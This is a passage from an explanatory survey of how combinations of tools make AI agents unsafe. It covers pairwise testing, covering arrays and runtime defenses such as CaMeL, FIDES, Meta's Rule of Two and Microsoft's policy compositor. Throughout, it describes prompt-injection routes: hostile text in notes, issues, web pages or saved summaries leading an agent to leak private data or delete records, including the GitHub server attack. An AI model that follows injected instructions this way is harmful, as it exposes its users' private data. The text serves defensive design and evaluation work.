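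For example, suppose an agent has three minimal unsafe pairs:

- the file reader and the email tool;
- the file reader and the web publisher;
- the calendar and the email tool.

Removing any one tool still leaves at least one pair that can leak private data. To prevent the leak, the developer has to remove either the file reader and the calendar, which leaves an agent that can send messages but has nothing private to put in them, or the email tool and the web publisher, which leaves an agent that can read everything but can't send it anywhere. The choice depends on what the agent is for.

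Searching for a small repair is feasible even without the list. There are 5,489 ways to remove at most three tools from 32, including removing none, and one closure computation is enough to check each.

Excluding two capabilities from a set of skills happens to be enough to prevent all ten of Wang and colleagues' patterns. Seven include sending data over the network, and the other three include starting programs. This would be a severe restriction, however, because the scanner found network access in 70.5% of the 1,520 skills.

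Writing the rules is harder than any of these computations. Thirty-two capabilities form 496 pairs, and somebody has to work out what each pair makes possible. A single missing rule can make an unsafe set look safe. It would help if a program could learn the rules from records of what agents have done. Spera states in the paper's abstract that a number of runs proportional to n²ᵏ/ε is enough, where n is the number of capabilities, k is the largest number of preconditions in a rule and ε is the tolerated error, but later lists the question as open. Even if that bound is right, learning rules with two preconditions for 32 capabilities at 1% error would take about 105 million runs, before any constant factor. A program also couldn't learn the rule for a dangerous combination that no agent in the records had carried out.

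### When one tool takes something away

The shortcut fails if a tool can remove a possibility as well as add one. *Optimizing Feature Interaction Detection*, by Fantechi, Gnesi and Semini, describes a metro train with an emergency handle that turns on the brake. Another feature disables the brake in tunnels, where safety regulations forbid stopping even during a fire. If the tunnel feature always acts last, a train with both features obeys the regulation. A train with only the handle can stop in a tunnel, so a safe set of features can have an unsafe subset.

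An agent can have the same structure. Suppose a user installs an upload tool, a scanner that searches every upload for secret keys, and a settings tool that can turn other tools off.

| Installed tools | Can a key leak? |
|---|---|
| Upload tool | Yes |
| Upload tool and scanner | No |
| Upload tool and settings tool | Yes |
| Upload tool, scanner and settings tool | Yes |

Adding the scanner makes the agent safe, but then adding the settings tool makes it unsafe again. The closure algorithm can't represent the scanner's effect because none of its rules remove items from its list.

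The simplest remedy is to compute the closure assuming that every safeguard a tool or user could turn off is off. If the result is safe, the agent doesn't depend on those safeguards. Otherwise, the developer should move the scanner into the host, where the settings tool can't reach it, and treat it as fixed.

The order in which tools act causes a different difficulty. If the train's two features can act in either order, the brake ends up on or off depending on which acted last, but a list of capabilities doesn't record order. One cautious rule for the calendar agent forbids sending email after listing the user's events, but allows the same two calls in reverse order. A closure that contains both capabilities would have to report a violation in both cases or in neither. A model checker can distinguish them, but only by following the states one by one, which brings back state explosion.

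### Whether checking pairs is enough

Schneider and colleagues give a neat example of three tools that fit together in every pair but not all at once. Each tool may run only in certain parts of a company's network, called zones:

- the first tool may run in zones A and B;
- the second may run in zones B and C;
- the third may run in zones A and C.

The first and second tools are both allowed in zone B, the second and third in C, and the first and third in A. No zone allows all three, so the system would accept any pair but rejects the full set. This is a conflict between permissions and doesn't mean the three tools would cause harm together, but it shows that checking only pairs can give the wrong answer even under very simple rules.

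Both zones and another rule in Schneider and colleagues' system can reject a set of tools even when every pair in it passes, although Schneider and colleagues say only zones can. The other rule can do this in the looser of the system's two modes, which doesn't require every tool to have clearance for the most sensitive data. It rejects a set that can send data out, handles data above the public level, and includes a tool whose policy forbids crossing the company's boundary. If each condition comes from a different tool, every pair passes but the full set fails.

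Neither kind of failure occurs in the paper's own catalogue. In the default mode, the system blocks 71.0% of the catalogue's tool pairs and 90.7% of its sets of three. In the looser mode, it blocks 32.5% and 47.4%. Working through the catalogue shows that every blocked set of three contains a blocked pair, so the sets of three add no new conflicts. Their rate is higher because each set contains three pairs, any of which can be blocked.

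Fantechi and colleagues prove that, for a class of systems, checking pairs of features is enough to detect interactions. In their framework, a feature has a condition and a list of actions that change a shared state. Two features interact if one prevents the other from acting, or if running them in different orders gives contradictory results. Whenever three features interact in this sense, at least two of them interact without the third.

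A pairwise check finds the conflict in the train example, even though three features seem to be needed to produce it. When there is smoke in a tunnel, one feature raises the fire alarm, another responds to the alarm by braking, and the tunnel feature disables the brake. The conflict is between the braking feature and the tunnel feature. The check finds it because it starts from every state in which both could act, including those where the alarm is already on, whatever turned it on.

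The theorem doesn't cover leaks. In the earlier example, the agent has three capabilities: reading outsiders' text, reading private data and sending messages. Each only adds to what the agent has, so none prevents another from acting and no two orders contradict each other. By this definition they don't interact, yet together they can leak the data. A pairwise check for leaks could also start from every possible state, including one in which the model has already collected private data on an outsider's instructions. It would then flag every tool that can send messages, which is safe but not very informative.

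Fantechi and colleagues also name two exceptions to their result. Three features can together run out of memory or time when any two would not. A program can also contain code that runs only when three options are on, so a mistake there stays hidden until someone selects all three. An agent's context is also limited, so three tools with long outputs could conceivably crowd out a safety instruction when any two would have left room for it.

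Telephone researchers disagreed about whether true three-way interactions existed. The organisers of the contest in 2000 said they did not, but gave no proof. In *Mechanism for 3-way Feature Interactions Occurrence and a Detection System*, Kawauchi and Ohta applied a detection algorithm to 120 combinations drawn from 12 services and found 82 three-way interactions in 42 of them, or 35% of the combinations. Twelve services make 220 sets of three, so the share could differ among the rest. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since an interaction that one group counts as three-way may count as two-way under another group's rules.

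Larger software systems contain interactions among many more features. Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues, in *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* (2013), looked at four systems and measured something different in each:

| System | Features | Kind of interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 9,102 | Code included only under a combination of settings |
| BusyBox, a set of Unix utilities | 792 | Paths through the program that need several features |
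| GCC, a compiler | 171 | Reported faults that need several options |
| Apache, a web server | 9 | Effects on speed that need several plug-ins |

Apel and colleagues found interactions among three or more features in all four systems, and some in Linux involved more than 30 settings. But the large interactions were mostly internal. Interactions among many features were rare in GCC and Apache, where the researchers counted effects that a user could notice. Those effects are the better comparison for agent safety, because harm happens outside the program. The researchers call their results preliminary and warn that developers of mature systems may have already fixed many interactions.

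### How many conditions a failure needs

Software testers similarly ask how many conditions must be true together before a program fails. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives a two-condition example, a microwave oven that fails only when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes.

One study analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data and compared them with earlier studies of other software. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have revealed 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, more than 70% of failures needed one or two conditions and none needed more than six. Testing pairs was less effective on the planning software of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft, where it revealed over 80% of some kinds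 of bug but only about half of the bugs in the program's engine and interface.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this pattern the interaction rule. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing combinations of four to six factors, because testing only pairs misses many failures. NIST's older summary of six studies, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

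The rule doesn't transfer directly to agents. Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing combinations of settings may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and an agent's behaviour depends heavily on the sequence of calls. A harm can also require more conditions than tools. The API key leak involved only two tools, a file tool and a git tool, but it had four conditions because it also needed a key in the configuration file and a public destination. The studies mostly describe accidents, whereas an attacker can look for a rare combination on purpose.

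### Eight test set-ups for 32 tools

If failures need few factors, a tester can cover them with surprisingly few tests, because one test can include many pairs. A covering array is a table that arranges this. Each row is a test set-up and each column is a tool, which is either on or off. For every pair of columns, some row has both tools on, some row has both off, and other rows have each one on without the other. Five set-ups are enough for four tools:

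| Set-up | File reader | Email | Calendar | Web publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | On | On | On | Off |
| 3 | On | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | Off | On | On |
| 5 | Off | On | On | On |

For 32 tools, eight set-ups are enough. Lawrence and colleagues give the minimum number of set-ups as the smallest n for which C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) is at least the number of tools. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. Seven set-ups can handle at most C(6, 4) = 15 tools, while eight can handle up to C(7, 4) = 35.

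*Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022) describes how to build the table of eight set-ups. Every tool is off in the first set-up, and each tool is on in a different group of four of the other seven. Any two tools are therefore both off in the first set-up. They are both on in at least one other, because two groups of four chosen from seven must overlap. Their groups are different but the same size, so each tool is also on in at least one set-up where the other is off.

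The number of set-ups needed to cover every on/off combination of any two tools grows very slowly as tools are added. All 651 skills would need only 13. Covering every on/off combination of any three tools takes more set-ups, with at least 16 needed for 32 tools.

If adding a tool could only extend what an agent can do, a tester would need just one set-up, with every tool on, to look for what the tools make possible. The other seven set-ups help when a harm depends on a tool being absent. At least one of them will have the upload tool on and the key scanner off, for example. But an array built to cover pairs need not include a set-up with the upload tool, the scanner and the settings tool all on, so it could miss the harm that occurs when the settings tool disables the scanner.

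### Installed together and used together

A covering array guarantees that two tools are available in the same test, but not that the agent will use both. Ordinary software normally reads the settings it receives, whereas an agent with 20 tools may need only two, and which two depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 short skills that completed patterns other than the dropper, neither model issued a harmful call in 24 runs.

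The tester has to write tasks that give the agent a reason to combine the tools. In their fuzzing study, Wu and colleagues wrote a prompt for each suspected chain of tools. This is much more work than preparing eight set-ups, because the number of prompts grows with the number of chains.

An agent may not use a dangerous pair of tools in every run, so testers have to repeat each test. If it uses the pair in 2% of runs, a tester needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Repeating each of the seven non-empty set-ups 149 times takes 1,043 runs, compared with 73,904 for testing the 496 pairs separately. The smaller number is enough only if the 2% rate holds when up to 20 tools are on. It may well not, because the other tools give the agent different ways to do the same job.

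Zhang and colleagues' experiments on agents that update their own hosts partly tested whether checking small combinations is enough. On the banking tasks, sets of three updates failed more than three quarters as often as pairs, so a tester who stopped at pairs would miss many failures. On the more varied benchmark, sets of three failed about a third as often as pairs. The researchers tested no sets of four, so the results don't show where a tester could safely stop.

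*Assessing the Degree of Feature Interactions that Determine a Model Prediction*, by Khadka, Shree and colleagues, tests the related idea that a machine-learning model's prediction often depends on interactions among only a few of its inputs. Even if that is true, the inputs to one prediction are very different from tools that an agent calls one after another.

Any fixed limit on how many tools are tested together probably works worst for private facts that an agent infers from several sources. Some of the cases Qiao and colleagues built needed five tools, so testing only sets of up to four would have missed them.

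## Preventing dangerous combinations while the agent runs

Developers can only check the tools they know about when they release an agent, and users add others later. Telephone networks had a similar problem. When features from different suppliers first interacted during a call, the network had to resolve any conflict immediately, often without a description of either feature.

### Conflicts settled during a telephone call

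The simplest method was fixed precedence, in which an engineer decides in advance which of two features takes priority. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems* (Reiff-Marganiec, 2002) describes programs called feature managers that look up each pair of features in a table before letting the second one act. Filling in the table requires details that competing companies keep to themselves.

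Precedence rules would help when two tools conflict directly. If one skill makes a folder private and another makes it public, the host can have a rule that keeps it private. But precedence rules would not have stopped the API key leak, because copying a file and publishing a folder don't conflict.

Dave Marples and Evan Magill built a feature manager that needed no table. It wrapped each feature in a layer of software that could copy the feature and restore its earlier state. The manager then worked as follows:

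1. It sent each event, such as a call arriving at a busy line, to every feature.
2. If more than one feature responded, it treated this as an interaction.
3. It tried one response on the copies, recorded everything that followed, went back and tried the next, until it had a tree of possible outcomes.
4. Once an operator had chosen a path through the tree, it sent the corresponding messages to the telephones. It could reuse the choice if the same interaction came up again.

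Reiff-Marganiec automated the choice with a version that discards outcomes known to be undesirable, prefers those that satisfy the most features, and uses priorities to decide among the rest.

An agent's host could similarly try a series of calls on a copy of the user's files. It would have to hold back every email and upload until it had examined the whole series, since it can't take back what it has sent. It would also need a rule against revealing keys. Without one, a host that prefers the outcome satisfying the most tools would choose the API key leak, because both tools do their jobs in that outcome.

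Many telephone methods ended the call when they found a conflict. Calder and colleagues thought this might not be a bad solution, because a single call is cheap and a cleverer resolution takes computing time and may still confuse the users. Ending an agent's session can do more harm. If a calendar tool moves a meeting by deleting it and creating a new one, a host that stops the agent between the two steps leaves the meeting deleted with no replacement.

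Negotiation looks for an outcome that everyone accepts. Griffeth and Velthuijsen, in *A Negotation Protocol for a Telecommunications Service Provisioning Environment*, describe a method from their papers of 1993 and 1994, in which a program represents each user. Suppose Olga rings Frank, who has forwarded his calls to Kate's phone, and Kate's phone accepts only callers who enter a code:

1. Olga's program proposes a call to Frank.
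2. Frank's program makes the proposal more specific: connect Olga to Kate's phone.
3. Kate's program can't accept a connection without the code. It infers that the goal is a call between Olga and Frank, looks for another way to achieve it, and proposes asking Olga for the code before connecting her.
4. Olga's program accepts, and the call goes through if she knows the code.

The programs find alternatives in a hierarchy of goals, which lists the ways to achieve each one. Users mark goals as acceptable or unacceptable, and a go-between passes proposals along and makes sure the exchange ends. If any outcome achieves the caller's goal and suits everyone, the method finds it.

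This would suit the calendar agent well. A plain block would stop the email that reveals the medical appointment, so the user's colleagues would not learn the new meeting time. A negotiating host could instead send the new time without the reason. But someone would have to write the hierarchy of goals for each kind of task, which seems practical for a calendar and much less practical for a general coding agent. Griffeth and Velthuijsen also left the problem of malicious participants for later work.

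Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave built the solution into the network's structure. In their architecture, Distributed Feature Composition, each feature is a separate box, and a call passes through the boxes in an order engineers set. A box can pass on, change or stop a signal, and it needs no information about which other boxes are in the chain. According to *Distributed Feature Composition*, a web page about the research, two major telecommunication systems based on this architecture went into service.

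A host could send every outgoing message through a similar chain that checks the recipient's address, scans for secret keys, and then encrypts the message. The scan has to come before encryption because a scanner can't detect keys in encrypted text. A fixed order works better for a host's safeguards than for its tools, since an agent is useful largely because the model can order its tools differently for each task.

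Apart from Jackson and Zave's architecture, few of these methods reached customers. Calder and colleagues knew of only two industrial implementations of run-time techniques. They guessed that companies had been able to use design-time methods to handle the interactions they met, and that changing the network would have cost too much. Agent developers have less reason to put off run-time techniques, since a host is much easier to change than a telephone network.

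### Rules that forbid a combination

Data leaks usually involve several tools working together, so a host needs rules about what tools can do in combination. The best-known rule, Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" from June 2025, is to avoid combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a channel that could send the data outside.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025, is broader. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

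- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with a fresh context, Meta's rule requires supervision, such as human approval. "Change state" covers actions like deleting a file, which the trifecta leaves out.

| Harm | Does the trifecta rule it out? | Does the Rule of Two rule it out? |
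|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text leads an agent to publish private files | Yes | Yes, unless someone supervises |
| A stranger's text leads an agent with no outside channel to delete customer records | No | Yes, unless someone supervises |
| A stranger's text leads an agent with no private data to deface a public wiki | No | No |
| An agent publishes the user's API key by accident | No | No |

Willison raised the third case as an objection to Meta's rule, because untrusted input and the power to change things can do damage even when nothing private is involved. The fourth case needs no hostile text, so the agent has only two of the properties and satisfies both rules. The same is true of the calendar agent if all its events come from the user. Both rules are meant to address prompt injection, not accidents like these, so a developer who follows them still has to deal with accidents.

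Meta's rule also depends on what counts as untrustworthy. One session might read a stranger's web page and save a summary, and a later session might open that summary alongside private data. If the host treats the agent's own files as trusted, each session has only two of the properties, yet the summary can carry the stranger's instructions into the session with the private data.

These rules are easy to apply because they require only a rough description of each tool. But an email assistant that can read and reply to incoming mail already has all three properties, so a developer can't learn from the rule how to make it safe without supervision. CapSplit-IB, the shield with a weighted list of dangerous combinations, is meant to preserve more of an agent's usefulness by changing the risky call.

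### Merging the policies of all the tools

Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft use a more detailed description. Their compositor gives each tool a six-part policy and merges the policies before a session starts.

| Part of the policy | What it records | How the compositor merges it |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Rules from a US government catalogue, each set to allow, restrict or deny | The strictest setting wins |
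| Classification | The most sensitive data the tool handles: public, internal, confidential or restricted | The highest level wins |
| Prohibition | Whether the tool's data must stay inside the organization | One prohibition binds the whole session |
| Direction | Whether the tool sends data out, takes data in, does both or works only internally | One outbound tool makes the session outbound |
| Zones | The parts of the network where the tool may run | Only zones that every tool allows remain |
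| Time limit | How long a session may last | The shortest limit wins |

The compositor refuses a session that has an outbound tool if any tool has a prohibition or the merged classification is confidential or higher. It also refuses one if the merged classification is above public and a control on data leaving the organization is set to deny. In the default "clearance" mode, every tool must itself have the merged classification. The alternative "taint" mode drops this requirement.

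Take a database query tool and a planning tool, and then add a cloud upload tool:

| | Database query | Planning | Both merged | Cloud upload | All three merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Confidential | Internal | Confidential | Public | Confidential |
| Sends data out | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time limit | 24 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Clearance mode | | | Refused | | Refused |
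| Taint mode | | | Allowed | | Refused |

Clearance mode refuses the first two tools because the planning tool lacks clearance for confidential data, even though nothing would leave the organization. Taint mode allows them and treats all of the planning tool's output as confidential. Both modes refuse the set once the upload tool is added, because confidential data could then leave the organization.

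The merge uses only maximums, minimums and intersections, so adding a tool can never loosen the result. Schneider and colleagues value this guarantee because it lets a reviewer concentrate on the new tool. The compositor must still merge the whole set, as the example of three tools with no common zone showed. The drawback is that using a tool to remove secrets from a document can't lower the session's classification, even when it would make an upload safe.

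### Labels that follow the data during a session

A tool with permission to read confidential files might open only public ones. The compositor therefore looks up the label of each document or record when the agent opens it. The session takes on the highest classification among the labels so far and any prohibition on sending data out, and neither can be undone before the session ends. If a later call would break a prohibition, the compositor ends the session.

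Schneider and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that reads public documents and product prices, then queries employees' salaries, which carry a prohibition. When the agent tries to upload a file, the compositor stops it. But the session could not have started under their own tool catalogue, because it classes the database tool as confidential and the upload tool as public and outbound, and both modes refuse that pair. They would also refuse the paper's harmless example, in which an agent queries a public product catalogue and posts a summary to the messaging service Slack.

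With this catalogue, the run-time labels therefore matter mainly when a tool reaches data above its declared level, such as when a web tool classed as public fetches an internal page. Even then, the paper's three run-time checks all depend on a prohibition, so they would not stop the agent from posting the internal page if it is confidential but has no prohibition attached. Adding the classification rule used at the start of the session to the run-time checks would close this gap.

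The API key leak exposes a different weakness. The agent used a file tool and ran git in the command shell. The catalogue classes file tools as confidential and the shell as restricted, so clearance mode refuses the session. Taint mode allows it, because the catalogue describes the shell as internal-only. That description is safe only if the host cuts off the shell's network access. Otherwise, the agent can upload the key without calling any tool that the compositor treats as outbound. If a developer corrects the description, the shell's own prohibition conflicts with its outbound direction, and the compositor refuses every session that includes the shell.

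### What the blocking rates mean

Schneider and colleagues applied the merge to every pair and triple of the 16 policies:

| | Clearance mode | Taint mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs blocked, out of 120 | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| Triples blocked, out of 560 | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |

In clearance mode, 91 of the 95 blocked pairs failed only because the two policies had different classifications. The other four combined email with an internal-only policy. If all 16 policies had been at the same level, the clearance check would have blocked nothing. The rates therefore depend heavily on how the policies are spread across the four levels, as Schneider and colleagues acknowledge.

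Researchers can't tell from a blocking rate how much harm the compositor prevents. To measure that, they would have to run attacks and ordinary tasks with and without the compositor, and count the leaks it stopped and the tasks it disrupted.

The rates do show a serious problem with usefulness. Both modes block an agent from combining web search with reading files, so the coding agent whose tools the catalogue imitates could not have all of those tools in one session. The email policy is incompatible with every other policy in both modes. The tool for asking the user a question comes under the planning policy, so an agent that can send email can't use it to ask whether an email is correct.

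Schneider and colleagues defend strictness by arguing that a company can notice and correct a wrongly blocked task but can't take back leaked data. They suggest refining policies that are too coarse and splitting long jobs into shorter sessions. Their argument is sound as long as people leave the system on, but Adam and colleagues doubt people will do so under blanket restrictions. Developers have an incentive to write permissive policies for their own tools, so Schneider and colleagues want a central security team to set minimum classifications.

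### CaMeL and FIDES

Using a single label for a whole session is crude because one private document then restricts everything the agent does afterwards. Information-flow control can instead label each piece of data and check where it goes.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that separates planning from reading. One model receives the user's request but none of the data that tools return, and writes a short program that sets out the tool calls. When the program needs to extract something from untrusted text, such as an address from a set of notes, it uses another model that can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the security policies.

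Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The program reads the notes, extracts an address and sends the document there. A hostile sentence in the notes can't add another step, because the planning model has already written the program and never sees the notes. The sentence could still make the program extract the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The interpreter catches this if the policy requires the recipient to be someone who may read the document.

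The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with prompt injections. It solved 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The models also had to process a little under three times as much text. These results are much better evidence about usefulness than a blocking rate, because the agents attempted the tasks.

CaMeL works least well when the plan depends on what the agent reads. In the attack on GitHub's server, for example, a user might ask the agent to "address" the open issues. No planner can write out the steps for that before the issues have been read. If the user only asks for a list of the issues, CaMeL can write the whole program in advance, and a hostile issue could not make that program open a private repository.

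Microsoft's FIDES, presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps the usual loop in which a model chooses one tool call at a time. It labels data by confidentiality and by integrity, meaning whether the source is trusted. If the model reads an untrusted web page, FIDES treats all its later decisions as untrusted, and a policy can forbid the model from taking important actions.

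To avoid this, FIDES can store the page in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the page. FIDES can also have a separate model answer a narrow question about the page, such as whether a review is positive, in a fixed format that leaves little room for hostile instructions. In tests on AgentDojo, hiding data this way let an agent securely complete a wider range of tasks. The gain depends on the task, because yes-or-no answers aren't enough for a model that has to work through a long, untrusted bug report.

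Both systems can lose track of data that passes through a tool whose behavior they don't model. In the API key leak, the final call might contain only a folder name, so the interpreter would have no indication that the folder now held a private value. To catch the leak, the file tool would have to save the label with the copy, and the git tool would have to check the labels of everything it uploaded. Blocking all uploads after the agent has read a private file is easier, but would also stop the harmless version of the task, in which the configuration file contains no secret.

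*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a system that puts a gateway between the agent and its MCP servers and labels whole tools as high or low in confidentiality. The labels are coarse because labelling each piece of data is difficult at scale. In the GitHub attack, the session becomes low-confidentiality when the agent reads public issues, and the gateway refuses the later attempt to read a private repository.

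This stops the attack earlier than necessary, since nothing leaks until the agent publishes something. It would also stop a developer's agent from reading private design notes about a public bug. The labels are also hard to apply in practice because GitHub's server uses one tool to read both public and private files. Either the tool has to report which kind it has read, or its developer has to split it in two. Ntousakis examines only this attack and doesn't measure the effect on ordinary tasks.

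Like CaMeL, *Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write code instead of calling tools directly. The agent uses a version of the programming language Scala that tracks which parts of a program can access resources such as files or the network. A compiler can then reject unsafe code before any of it runs, whereas CaMeL's interpreter may detect a forbidden call halfway through a job.

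### Separate sessions and sandboxes

A host can also prevent dangerous combinations by splitting the tools between separate sessions. One agent might read strangers' bug reports without access to anything private, while another works on private code and never sees the reports. Jing and colleagues find the same idea in many recent designs, under names such as privilege separation and virtualization. They favour boundaries that the system enforces over instructions that the model is meant to follow.

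The sessions usually have to exchange some information, and its form determines how much protection remains. A written summary from the first agent may include the attacker's instructions. If the first agent can send only an issue number and one of eight categories, an attacker can still influence which ones it sends but can't insert a sentence. The second agent also receives less detail, such as that issue 14 concerns a crash, but not which button caused it.

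Data can also leak in the other direction. Ntousakis suggests that an agent working with sensitive data could start a separate low-confidentiality session to get information from a public source. The request itself might reveal sensitive data. For example, an agent that asks another to look up clinics for a particular disease has disclosed something about its user, even if it receives only public addresses in return.

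Sessions that share a disk are not fully separate. The compositor lets an operator set a new session's starting classification, so that a job split across sessions can keep its label. But sessions start as public by default, so unless someone sets the level or labels the saved files, the next session may treat a confidential session's results as public.

Sandboxes isolate a program instead of a conversation. Adam and colleagues point out that running an agent in a container, which cuts it off from the rest of the machine, also keeps its useful work inside the container. A sandbox around a whole tool server avoids this but applies one fixed policy to every request. They propose small sandboxes inside each tool, around actions such as writing a file or opening a network connection. The user's program sends a policy with each call, such as permission to write only in the current project's folder.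 An automatic analysis of the tool's code checks that the developer has put a sandbox around every such action.

For the API key leak, the policy could forbid the agent from copying files from the old project into one it will publish. But the program that writes the policy would need information about both the key and the later upload, and the user asked for the copy before the upload. Adam and colleagues assume a suitable policy already exists and study how to enforce it.

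### Asking the user

Most of these systems have cases they can't decide and leave to the user. The Rule of Two requires supervision when an agent has all three properties, and Doshi and colleagues propose confirmation as one of four enforcement levels. A person can supply facts that no label contains, such as whether a colleague already knows about a medical appointment.

But people stop reading approval requests that are nearly always harmless. Doshi and colleagues cite research on this habituation, and Adam and colleagues add that a user may not understand what a shell command will do. In the API key case, the agent would have asked permission to let git upload the new project, as the developer had requested. A careful developer could approve that without remembering that a file copied earlier contained a key.

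A better confirmation request would describe the result of the combination: "This upload includes a file copied from your old project, and the file appears to contain an API key." To write it, the host has to connect the two calls, which requires the same tracking as information-flow control. Confirmation is therefore a poor substitute for data labels and works best on top of them, for the few cases they can't settle.

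The host can also ask the user to confirm fewer calls. Apache Magpie's *RFC AI 0002*, a design for agents that help maintain open-source software, requires confirmation for changes that other people can see. If an agent makes 60 calls and only two post something publicly, the user sees two requests instead of 60. This rule would have given the developer a chance to stop the API key leak, since the upload was public. It wouldn't protect private files from deletion, so a host needs a similar rule for actions that can't be undone.

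### Labels in the Model Context Protocol

All these methods need to know what a tool can do, and a common standard is the obvious place to record it. The versions of the MCP specification published in 2025 let a server attach four true-or-false hints to each tool:

- whether it only reads;
- whether its changes may be destructive;
- whether repeating the same call has no further effect;
- whether it deals with an open world of outside entities, as a web search does.

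Under the specification, hosts should distrust these optional hints unless they come from a trusted server. If a server gives no hints, the host should assume that the tool may make destructive changes and may interact with the outside world. A host that asked for confirmation based on these assumptions would interrupt the user for almost every unlabelled tool.

The hints don't provide enough information to check for the lethal trifecta. None of them records whether a tool handles private data. The open-world hint covers both reading untrusted text and sending data out, which the trifecta treats separately. Adding the read-only hint only partly separates the two, because a tool that only fetches web pages can still leak a secret.

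Doshi and colleagues proposed their required labels in January 2026, and in May Ntousakis reported open proposals to add further annotations to the protocol. SAMOS uses separate labels for the confidentiality of what a tool reads and of where it writes. It also has optional lists of the network addresses, folders and programs a tool needs, and a host could turn these lists into sandbox permissions.

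Those lists would be the safest labels to adopt first, because a host can enforce them without trusting the developer. Confidentiality labels need more care, because the same file tool may open a public manual in one call and a file containing an API key in the next.
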